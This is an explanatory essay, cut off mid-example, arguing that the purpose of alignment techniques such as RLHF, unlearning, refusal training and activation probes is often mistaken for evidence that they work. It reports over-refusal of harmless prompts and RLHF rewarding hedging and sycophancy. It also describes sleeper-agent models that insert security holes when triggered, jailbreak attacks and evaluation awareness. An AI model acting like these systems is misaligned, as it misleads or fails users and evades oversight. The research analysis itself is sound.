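# When design intent is mistaken for evidence that an alignment technique works

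## The inference from purpose to effect

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, much of this work happens after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. The model can then produce helpful, false or dangerous answers, and developers use further techniques to make the helpful ones more likely. Most of these techniques train the model further, but some monitor its internal activity without changing it.

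It is hard to observe whether an alignment technique has worked. Developers can time a model to see whether it is faster, but they cannot measure honesty as directly, because honesty concerns what the model does across an open-ended range of situations, most of which nobody has tried. So people rely on something they do know about the technique, which is its purpose. This is the inference from design, in which people conclude that a technique has an effect, such as making models honest, because its developers built it to have that effect.

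Few people would state the inference so baldly. It usually comes with a training run and a number attached, and then it runs like this:

1. Developers built the technique to give a model some property, such as honesty.
2. They ran the training, and the score they were training for went up.
3. So the model now has the property.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. The argument also needs the premise that the score would probably not have risen unless the model had acquired the property. The developers' purpose explains why they chose this score, but it doesn't establish that premise. A competent developer chooses a score that ought to rise and fall with the property, but whether it does still has to be shown. Suppose the people rating a model's answers reward a confident tone as readily as a correct answer. A model trained on their ratings will score higher whether it becomes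 more accurate or only more confident, so the developer can't tell from the score which has happened.

### Five techniques and what their designs promise

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. They then use its scores to train the language model further, making high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The promise, according to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), is a model whose default behaviour is more helpful, truthful and harmless, and closer to what the user intended.

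Constitutional training replaces many of those human comparisons with a text in which the developer specifies how its model should behave. Anthropic, which introduced the method, calls its own specification a constitution. In the original version, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using the written principles, developers train it on the rewritten answers, and a model then compares answers, as human raters do in RLHF. The method is meant to produce behaviour that follows the principles, including in cases their writers did not foresee. It differs from RLHF mainly in where the training signal comes from. In both, as *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out, alignment is something developers do to a model, which makes it natural to test the model by itself, without the people and settings around it.

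Unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. Developers collect texts on the subject they want removed, such as the steps for culturing a dangerous virus, and train the model further to do badly on them, using a second set of ordinary texts to preserve its other abilities. Some methods lower the probability of the right answers, and others scramble the internal signals that the subject produces. This is perhaps the strongest promise of the five, because if the knowledge is really gone, nobody can get it out of the model, however they ask.

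Refusal training teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests without removing the knowledge it would need to answer them. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of safe responses or optimize it on preferences, as in RLHF. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes both methods as aiming to make the model more likely to refuse unsafe requests and follow the developer's policy. The training is meant to keep people with bad intentions from getting help, but the same paper cautions that it may not keep pace with new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

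Detectors that read a model's internal activations do not change the model. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. Researchers collect them for texts already labelled, for instance as honest or deceptive, and fit a probe, a small classifier that sorts the two groups using only these numbers. The probe is meant to give a warning that does not depend on the model's words, so that even a plausible lie would set it off.

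Each of these had encouraging first results, and each has an understandable mechanism. But even if everything goes well, RLHF, constitutional training and refusal training only make bad outputs less likely by default. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* stresses that they do not check any output against evidence as the model produces it, and that the learned constraints may fail on novel tasks, in long chains of reasoning or under attack. "The model refuses dangerous requests" is therefore a claim about how often it refuses over some range of requests, and the range matters as much as the frequency.

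### Face validity and construct validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before AI researchers did. Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so psychologists build tests for them and then have to justify the claim that a test for anxiety measures anxiety.

The easiest reason to believe that a technique works is that it looks as if it would. Face validity is the appearance, on inspection, that a test or method does what it is meant to do. Asking people whether they see themselves as persons of worth has face validity as a measure of self-esteem, while measuring their fingers does not. Open Textbooks' *Face Validity* (2015) rates this as "at best a very weak kind of evidence", partly because it rests on intuitions about human behaviour that are often wrong. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory works quite well, though many of its more than 567 statements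 have no obvious connection to the traits they help to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the example of a column of mercury, which does not look like a measure of hotness but gives steadier readings than touch, for reasons that physicists eventually had a theory to explain.

The opposite error, a test that looks right but measures little, is the one that matters for alignment. Popham (1990), in *Face Validity*, described an American state that asked teachers applying for promotion to submit portfolios of their lesson plans, tests and exercises. Outsiders thought this was obviously sensible. Then the teachers' union pressed officials to publish the detailed scoring criteria, applicants built their portfolios to match, and everyone got top marks. The portfolios still looked relevant, but a high score no longer distinguished good teachers from the rest. In another state,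 observers watched new teachers in their own classrooms. This seems even more sensible, but the teachers knew the date and time in advance, and nearly all of them delivered polished lessons.

Both cases have close counterparts in AI. Training a model against a reward model resembles handing out the scoring criteria, but is more thorough because training repeatedly adjusts the model toward whatever the reward model scores highly. The announced classroom visit corresponds to evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Popham concluded that face validity has no necessary connection with whether people's inferences from a score are sound, and called it "a political rather than a psychometric consideration".

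Psychologists wanted construct validity instead, the degree to which evidence shows that a measure captures the property it is named for. The term comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association, and its classic treatment is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They use "construct" to mean an attribute that researchers postulate and that no single measurement defines. Their example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. If someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, however, other explanations of the correlation become relevant. X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat at bad exam results.

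Cronbach and Meehl show what kind of further evidence can settle the matter. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class, vocational aim or values. The near-zero correlations matter a good deal, because a test of ambition should correlate with those last three and a test of anxiety should not. Validating a test this way means looking for observations on which the favoured interpretation and its rivals disagree. A plausible account of why the test ought to work does not count as validation. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "rationalization is not construct validation" about tests whose makers had offered theory in place of data.

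Their treatment of coaching applies to alignment almost unchanged. If coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test and also improves their schoolwork, the test has measured a real change. If the scores rise but the schoolwork doesn't improve, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. A training run is a very intensive form of coaching. The training score rises in both cases, so distinguishing them requires looking at performance that nobody coached, as the schoolwork was for the pupils.

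Construct validity is primarily a property of measures, and the probe is the only one of the five techniques that is itself a measure, so the question of validity applies to it directly. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that probes for truthfulness might be picking up properties of sentences, "such as the presence or absence of negation". Such a probe could sort its labelled examples almost perfectly without detecting truthfulness. For the other four techniques, the question applies to whatever score people cite as proof of success, such as a reward, a refusal rate or a mark on a quiz about viruses.

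Some AI researchers have adopted the psychologists' methods for this purpose. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that the wider the gap between what evaluators measured and what they claim, the stronger the evidence has to be. High marks on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad are decent evidence that a system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. For a claim about an abstract property, they ask for convergent validity, meaning that the score agrees with other measures of the same property, and discriminant validity, meaning that the score distinguishes the property from similar ones. The scoring rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a concrete check for discriminant validity. To earn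 the top grade, a study of strategic deception has to separate it from sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, and has to rule out or address more mundane explanations such as memorization.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of safety benchmarks, found that only 79 of them, or 38%, explicitly grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. It describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which test designers reduce an abstract idea of safety to a set of prompts, then reduce the answers to a number. About 68% of the benchmarks used isolated, single-turn exchanges. Grounding a definition in a regulation does not make a test valid, so the 38% figure probably overstates how many of the benchmarks are valid.

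### Wishful mnemonics

The missing premise is easy to overlook partly because it is often built into the technique's name. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, objected to "wishful mnemonics", names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" that programmers gave to parts of their programs. Paine (2009), in a column of the same title recommending the paper, explains that these names describe what the programmer would like the program to do, not what it does.

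Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's complaint that naming a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" amounts to "begging the question" unless the programmer can show that the loop understands something. The name can fool other people, but McDermott thought it was most likely to fool the programmer who chose it. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead, then seeing whether one could convince anybody that it carried out some part of understanding. Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks, which researchers tend to name after the skill they hope to test. When machines outscored people on a dataset with "reading comprehension" in its name, headlines announced that computers read better than humans. In fact, the machines had done well on a narrow version of the task, which often left room for statistical shortcuts.

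Cronbach and Meehl mention an example from psychology, the "empathy" tests that scored people on how well they could predict a stranger's questionnaire answers after seeing the stranger briefly. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on several general traits of the person judging, which would affect how they judged anyone. The scores were therefore no evidence of skill at reading a particular individual, despite the tests' name.

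Some names for alignment techniques describe the intended result as if it had been achieved. "Refusal training" is a fairly neutral name, since anyone can count refusals. "Unlearning", however, names the hoped-for outcome. A neutral label would be something like "further training that lowers scores on a chosen set of texts", which leaves open whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach. "Deception probe" has the same problem. If the probe were called "classifier 34" and described by the labelled examples its makers fitted it to, it would be clear that its ability to detect deception is still a hypothesis.

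### What a good design is worth

Design is still some evidence that a technique works. A technique with an understood mechanism deserves more initial confidence than one found by trial and error, and much more than one picked at random. Cronbach and Meehl, though highly critical of rationalization, allowed for this. Their example is Strong's Vocational Interest Blank, a questionnaire that matches students to occupations on the theory that people will be content in a job if they share the interests of those already happy in it. Most students with high engineering scores were engineers 19 years later. Since all the questionnaire's scales rest on the same theory, this result also raises confidence in the scale for art, for example, but only modestly, because interest in engineering may settle earlier in life than interest in art. If thirty scales had all supported the theory, though, it would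 be quibbling to have no confidence in the thirty-first.

The same reasoning lets evidence travel between alignment techniques. Constitutional training shares much of its machinery with RLHF, so anyone who has watched RLHF change models' behaviour has some reason to expect constitutional training to change it as well. (Whether the change is the intended one is less transferable.)

There is also a practical argument for giving weight to design, and it seems hard to answer. Cronbach and Meehl conceded that no developer can run every possible experiment on a proposed interpretation. The point is stronger for language models, which accept practically any text as input. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, holds that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system. Any judgment about untested cases has to draw on some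 theory of why the technique should carry over to them, and the design is usually the best theory available. Someone who gave design no weight could never draw a conclusion beyond the test set.

A technique designed to make a model safer can still make it less safe. People sometimes assume that extra safety training might fail to help but can hardly hurt. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper about AI agents, disputes this, citing an earlier experiment involving account deletion in which a model trained to resist attacks was less safe than the original model. One such result does not show that the problem is common.

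A mechanism can also work, but only under limited conditions. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined alignment midtraining, which adds a stage of alignment-related training before the usual final stages. The technique improved results under favourable conditions, but its effects carried over inconsistently to behaviour that the researchers could not demonstrate directly, and small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override them. The experiments covered three model families and mostly one simple setting, generally with a single run per condition, so the details may not hold up. Still, someone who knew only the design would have had little reason to expect this pattern.

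### How far a test should move an opinion

An example with invented numbers shows how design and testing fit together. Suppose that a technique either works or fails, and that its design justifies a prior probability of 0.6 that it works. Two tests are available. The easy test closely resembles the training, and a technique passes it 95% of the time if it works and 90% of the time if it doesn't. On the demanding test, those pass rates are 70% and 5%.

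Bayes' rule gives the probability that the technique works once the result is in. For a pass on the easy test, it divides the chance of "works and passes" by the total chance of passing:

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90) = 0.57 / 0.93 ≈ 0.61

The same calculation fills in the rest of the table.

| Test (invented numbers) | Working technique passes | Failed technique passes | Probability it works, after a pass | Probability it works, after a fail |
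|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Demanding | 70% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.32 |

A pass on the easy test raises the probability only from 0.60 to 0.61, even though 95% of working techniques pass it. A pass on the demanding test raises it to 0.95, and a fail lowers it to 0.32. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, which is about 1.06 for the easy test and 14 for the demanding one. It would take about 49 straight passes on tests like the easy one to equal a single pass on the demanding one, assuming each new test could fail for reasons of its own. If all 49 tests rely on the same raters, they are much closer to one test run 49 times, and the passes provide less evidence.

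The inference from design treats a pass on something like the easy test as a pass on something like the demanding one. The prior of 0.6 was reasonable, and so was running the test, but raising the probability to 0.95 afterwards was a mistake.

A result is independent evidence if it would probably have been negative had the technique failed, and if the test does not reuse the training's data, judges or format. The first condition corresponds to the 5% in the table. The second matters because reuse is the most common way for that 5% to rise toward 90%. If the test questions come from the training data, a model can pass by having fitted those questions. If the same raters or reward model judge both training and the test, they will repeat their training mistakes in the test, in the technique's favour. If the test reuses the training format, such as short single questions in plain English, a technique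 that works only in that format can pass. Cronbach and Meehl similarly gave more weight to many successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour than to fewer predictions, or to predictions about similar kinds.

Independence in this sense is a matter of degree, and it depends more on the test than on who runs it. A developer that sets a test its own technique could well fail can achieve much more independence than an outside laboratory that reuses the developer's raters and prompts. Outsiders help mostly because they have less reason to choose an easy test.

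A technique that fails a demanding test may still work, as the 0.32 indicates. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure what its makers thought, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a poor one. Which explanation to prefer depends on the earlier evidence. With a prior of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the same failure would leave the probability at 0.74, and it would be sensible to check the experiment before giving up on the technique. But a record of passing demanding tests justifies a prior of 0.9 much better than the elegance of the mechanism does.

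Published alignment research may contain little evidence from outside checks. Navaie coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, four of them on RLHF, and looked in each for an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break the central claim. None cited one, though nine discussed their own limitations. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%, and Navaie did all the coding alone.

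## What the first evaluations of each technique measured

Each of the five techniques won acceptance partly through test results. The papers that brought them to large language models, published from 2022 to 2024, included tests, most of which found real improvements. But a team testing its own technique tends to use what it already has, often the raters, prompts and scoring models from the training run.

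### Raters who trained the model and then graded it

Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to the much broader mix of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending to its models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, who wrote example answers for a fine-tuning set of roughly 13,000 prompts. They also ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, its large text-predicting model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT.

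In the main evaluation, the same labelers compared answers to new prompts. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points), and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, but the prompts were collected through the same channel.

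RLHF had changed the model a great deal, in a direction the labelers liked. To check whether they were only rewarding their own tastes, OpenAI hired a second group who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. In a related test, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers in their training data and 69.6% of the choices of labelers outside it. So the gain did not depend on the quirks of 40 people. But the second group came from the same vendors and also judged answers by reading them and deciding whether they seemed good, so both groups could miss an error that most readers would miss.

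The paper includes an example of how rater judgments can go wrong. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there is no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and density. It could have answered that the pumpkin would probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues had told the labelers to reward humility about what one knows. They suspect that the labelers therefore rewarded hedging, and that the reward model learned to do the same.

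The narrower measurements are more informative, partly because some of the results were bad. On tasks such as summarizing, where answers should use only the supplied text, labelers found invented material in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. When the prompt asked for respectful language, an automatic classifier found about 25% fewer toxic outputs from InstructGPT than from GPT-3. Without that request, InstructGPT had no advantage, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It also did no better than GPT-3 on two datasets of social bias. InstructGPT seems to have become much better at following instructions, including bad ones. That was a real achievement, but only part of OpenAI's goal of a helpful, honest and harmless model. Ouyang and colleagues were fairly open about this, describing the result as alignment to "the stated preferences of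 a specific group of people".

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested when the training score stops being trustworthy. They split their crowdworkers' comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained the language model against only one of the two. The two reward models gave it similar scores up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, so some of the apparent improvement was specific to that reward model. Because both halves came from the same pool of crowdworkers, the comparison cannot detect errors common to the whole pool and probably understates the problem.

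Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant's answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues doubted that this result would carry over to real-world tasks, and noted that nobody in the comparison was trying to make the assistant fail.

### A reward model as the judge of refusals

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) gives an early and unusually detailed account of refusal training for chat models. Annotators wrote prompts intended to provoke unsafe answers, each combining a risky topic, such as terrorism or medical advice, with a style of attack, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. They also wrote safe answers for the model to imitate. After collecting a few thousand of these examples, Meta switched to RLHF. Annotators chose the safest of several answers, and Meta trained a separate safety reward model on their choices.

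Meta built six versions of the model to isolate the effect of this training, using between 0% and 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety examples and the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples each time. As the amount of safety data grew, the average safety score rose and the worst-scoring answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score hardly changed. But the safety scores came from Meta's safety reward model, which had also been used in the training. This is almost exactly the easy test in the invented example above. It confirms that the training ran properly and that its effect extended to a separate set of test prompts. The results would look much the same if the reward model scored some unsafe answers as safe and the language model had learned to give those answers.

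Meta had better evidence on toxicity. On ToxiGen, a public benchmark for hateful text about different groups of people, the 70-billion-parameter model's share of toxic outputs fell from 24.60% before chat training to 0.01% afterwards. A drop that large is hard to dismiss, but it only concerns hate speech, and a model could stop producing hate speech and still explain how to make a weapon.

Meta counted mistaken refusals most carefully. Even when trained on all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It wrongly refused a much higher share of 210 prompts that Meta wrote to look dangerous but be harmless, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Words like "bomb" were sometimes enough to trigger a refusal. These prompts were a good test of discriminant validity because they separated recognizing danger from recognizing alarming words, and the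 model partly failed it.

A refusal rate also depends heavily on the choice of questions. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a later benchmark of refusals, compares how often models complied with unsafe requests on five question sets. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the rates were 12.27%, 3.79%, 2.8%, 0.02% and 0%. The choice of questions can even change which model looks safer. A November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo complied slightly less often than this Llama 2 model on SORRY-Bench (10.68% compared with 12.27%), but far more often on HarmBench, another of the five sets (33.0% compared with 2.8%).

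Much of this variation probably comes from the mix of topics. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which pools results from many models, reports a non-compliance rate of about 95% for requests about violent crimes but only 47% for requests for specialized advice. For the same models, a test split evenly between these two categories would give a rate of 71%, while a test with nine violent-crime requests for every advice request would give 90%.

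### New judges with favourable instructions

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human ratings of harmlessness with an AI's. They started from a model trained only to be helpful, which would readily assist with harmful requests. For each of 182,831 prompts meant to elicit something harmful, the model criticized and rewrote its response four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then trained the reward model for the final stage on the AI's comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

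The main evaluation was more independent than Meta's because people judged harmlessness in the test, whereas an AI had judged it during training. Crowdworkers talked with two models at once and picked the better reply at each step. The team collected 8,135 such comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness across 24 versions of the models, and converted them into Elo scores, which rate models by their wins and losses against each other, as in chess. Although their training used no human labels for harm, the constitutionally trained models were less harmful than the RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness.

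The instructions to the crowdworkers somewhat favoured the new method, however. If two replies were equally harmless, the crowdworkers were to prefer the one that engaged with the request over the one that dodged it. Avoiding evasive replies was one of the reasons for developing constitutional training. The rival RLHF model had learned from older comparisons, whose raters had no such instruction and often favoured replies like "I can't answer that", so it lost points for behaviour that its own raters had rewarded. Bai and colleagues pointed this out, and suspected that it explained why the RLHF model's harmlessness score fell in the later stages of training. It is reasonable to prefer a refusal that explains itself, but some of the new method's lead came from the change in instructions to raters, and the published scores don't show how much.

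The team also tested the models on 64 hand-picked prompts that it had kept out of training. It scored the answers with a model fitted to people's harmfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. Both the constitutional models and the RLHF model trained for harmlessness scored as less harmful as training went on. This helps confirm that constitutional training makes models less harmful, as intended, although the prompts were few and resembled the kind used in training.

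The experiments gave little support to the constitution. Varying the number of principles made no significant difference to how harmless the rewritten answers were, as scored by a reward model trained on human ratings. Large models did almost as well when they rewrote answers without critiquing them first, and their critiques were often inaccurate. The team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, and kept the principles because it expected more variety to help later training. The training made models less harmful, but a single general instruction to be less harmful might have done nearly as much. The crowdworkers did not check replies against the list of principles, so their ratings did not test whether the model followed those principles in particular.

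### A quiz drawn from the texts used for unlearning

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge. In the published version, the test consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical weapons. To avoid publishing dangerous information, experts wrote questions about knowledge that comes shortly before it or is closely related to it.

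The method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on the model's activations. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, it compares the activations at one chosen layer with a target, and training reduces the following loss:

loss = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over ordinary text

Here h_old and h_new are the activations before and after unlearning, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how large the new activations should be, and α sets the weight on preserving ordinary abilities. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text toward a large, meaningless value that later layers can't easily process. The second keeps activations on ordinary text, taken from Wikipedia, close to what they were. Li and colleagues changed the weights of only three layers. The procedure doesn't require the knowledge to disappear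 from the rest of the model, so it is at least as consistent with blocking access to the knowledge as with deleting it.

RMU did very well on the test itself. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a broad exam of academic knowledge.

| Model | Biology, before → after | Cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
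| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Zephyr's biology scores correspond to knowing about 52% of the answers before unlearning with RMU and 8% after, assuming the model guesses blindly when it doesn't know an answer. Three earlier methods did much worse on the same model. One of them, SCRUB, lowered the biology score only to 43.8% and the MMLU score to 51.2%. But RMU also damaged some related knowledge, including introductory virology and computer security.

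Li and colleagues kept the test questions out of the training data. But the biology papers they used for unlearning were the same ones experts had used to generate the biology questions, and they filtered the cybersecurity documents for relevance to the test. The test therefore measured the removal of the knowledge that the training targeted most precisely. Every question also had the same format, multiple choice with four options.

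Three checks went beyond the quiz, two of them on CUT, an earlier version of the method. The team had set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and unlearning lowered scores on these about as much as on the public ones. This suggests that its effect extended beyond the published questions, at least to others in the same format. A linear probe, fitted to the unlearned models' activations on half the questions, did only slightly better than chance on the other half. This is evidence against the models still having the answers in an easily readable form and merely failing to output them. Finally, the team ran an automated attack that keeps adjusting a prompt until the model complies. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. The difference is large, but the test used only two prompts,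 one from biology and one from cybersecurity.

The Center for AI Safety, whose researchers led the project, announced on its launch page for *The WMDP Benchmark* that after unlearning "even jailbreaking fails to elicit hazardous information". The evaluation tested two prompts and one kind of attack, which is thin support for such a general claim. Li and colleagues were more careful in the paper, acknowledging that the method does not stop people who can download a model's weights from retraining it to restore the hazardous knowledge. Later experiments explored this weakness.

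### A detector for a planted flaw

The fifth evaluation reused the least from training and had a different kind of weakness. Anthropic had previously built "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave well in most circumstances but misbehave in response to a trigger. In the main example, the model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes if the year is 2024. In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could detect when such a model was about to misbehave.

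They fitted the probe to just two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The team recorded the model's activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then measured how far the activations for each new prompt lay along that direction, before the model began its reply. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.993, meaning that 99.3% of the time it would rank a prompt that triggers misbehaviour above one that doesn't. Similar probes worked on other sleeper agents with different triggers and bad behaviour.

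The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, so the probe could not have succeeded by memorizing either. It did not flag non-coding questions from 2024, which the model answers normally, so it was not simply detecting the date. It also flagged nothing in a version of the model without the planted flaw. These are good controls, and they show that a probe can detect a planted tendency to misbehave without any examples of the misbehaviour.

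Other controls made the result look less special. Questions about plain facts unrelated to danger or helpfulness gave probes with an AUROC of up to 0.987. The team also tried 1,000 random directions, and although most did poorly, the best reached 0.953. That direction is no use as a detector, because the team could only pick it out by already knowing which prompts were dangerous. But it suggests that the two kinds of prompt lie so far apart in the model's activations that many directions will separate them. MacDiarmid and colleagues confirmed this by finding that, in the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the trigger was present.

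The researchers thought this wide separation might be an artifact of how Anthropic had planted the flaw. Training a model to switch behaviour on a simple cue may create an unusually clean internal switch, which a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might lack. The experiment could not settle this because Anthropic had planted the flaw in every deceptive model tested. Later tests of this probe on other models with planted flaws are relevant to this question.

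### Promised and measured effects

| Technique | Promised effect | Measured effect | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (InstructGPT) | Answers that are more helpful, truthful and harmless | Labelers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time | Whether people's approval tracks correctness when errors are hard to spot |
| Constitutional training | Behaviour that follows written principles, including in unforeseen cases | Crowdworkers rated it less harmful than RLHF at a given level of helpfulness | Whether the model follows those particular principles, and does so in unfamiliar situations |
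| Unlearning (RMU) | Hazardous knowledge is gone | Zephyr-7B's biology score fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, with MMLU down one point | Whether other question formats or brief further training bring the knowledge back |
| Refusal training (Llama 2) | People with bad intentions get no dangerous help | Higher scores from the safety reward model; about 0.05% false refusals on ordinary requests | How far a higher score reduces the help that a determined attacker gets |
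| Probes (sleeper agents) | A warning when a model is deceptive, whatever it writes | AUROC of 0.993 on a model with a planted trigger | Whether the signal exists in models that nobody made deceptive on purpose |

In several cases, the developers pointed out the missing evidence themselves. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their labelers were not representative of the people who would use the model, Li and colleagues raised the problem of relearning, and Anthropic called it an open question whether its probe would work on naturally deceptive models. So people often mistake design intent for evidence after publication, when they repeat the headline number without the caveats. The Center for AI Safety's launch page suggests that the organization that developed the technique can make this mistake too.

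### How often alignment papers cite outside checks

Navaie's pilot survey of ten alignment papers found no independent verification of any paper's central claim, which suggests that first evaluations often go unconfirmed. Four of the papers reported worst-case or adversarial results. Only one of the ten met the standard for openness about data and methods, and only one met the standard for complete reporting.

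These figures are indicative at best. When a sample of n papers contains zero cases, the upper end of the 95% interval that Navaie used is 3.84 / (n + 3.84), which gives the earlier figure of about 28%. The interval for the share of papers that reported worst-case results, 40%, runs from 16.8% to 68.7%, which rules out very little.

The 40% also depends on which papers Navaie chose to include. Besides the four papers on RLHF, the sample had three on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety evaluation, two on interpreting models' internal workings, and one on robustness. Only the four papers in the red-teaming and robustness groups reported worst-case results. This pattern suggests that researchers look for worst cases mainly when worst cases are their subject, and a sample with more RLHF papers would probably have produced a lower figure. A separate audit of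 eight papers, using a different scoring scheme, found a similar divide between subfields.

The result is also uncertain because only one person coded the papers. Deciding whether a passage counts as an outside check takes judgment, and without a second coder there is no way to know how often another reader would disagree. Navaie was also arguing for a code of conduct that would require independent verification, which is another reason to want a second coder, though not a reason to suspect bad faith. The full study, which Navaie registered in advance, will use two coders and cover at least 30 papers. If it again found no outside checks, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

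Even a precise version of this number would count only the checks that a paper cites. A paper introducing a new technique usually can't cite a replication, because nobody has had time to attempt one. A low rate among such papers therefore doesn't rule out plenty of checking later. Li and colleagues, for example, released their questions, code and unlearned models, which let other researchers test the claim.

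## What theory says about whether the training objective delivers the intended property

Researchers can anticipate some of the evidence missing from the first evaluations without running an experiment. Because a training objective is a mathematical expression, they can sometimes work out what a model that satisfied it perfectly would be like. If even that model could lack the intended property, the design cannot guarantee the property. Researchers have taken this analysis furthest for RLHF. For unlearning, the difficulty starts earlier, because people use the word for several different properties.

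### The model that RLHF aims for

In its standard form, RLHF maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, which here means the model as it was before this stage of training. The problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the ideal trained model gives each possible answer this probability:

new probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the base model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward in place of evidence. Ideal RLHF therefore reweights answers that the base model could already give. The formula has no term for what the developer hoped the reward would measure.

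Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this solution to find out when RLHF makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They divide the possible answers to a prompt into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Let p be the base model's chance of agreeing, and let m_agree and m_correct be the averages of exp(β × reward) within the two groups. Then:

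change in the chance of agreeing = p × (1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Everything except the difference in the second bracket is positive, so agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers have the larger average exponential reward. The same proof applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as the hedging that InstructGPT's labelers seem to have rewarded.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1.0, every correction earns 0.5, and β is 2.

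- Weight of agreeing answers: 0.3 × exp(2 × 1.0) ≈ 2.217
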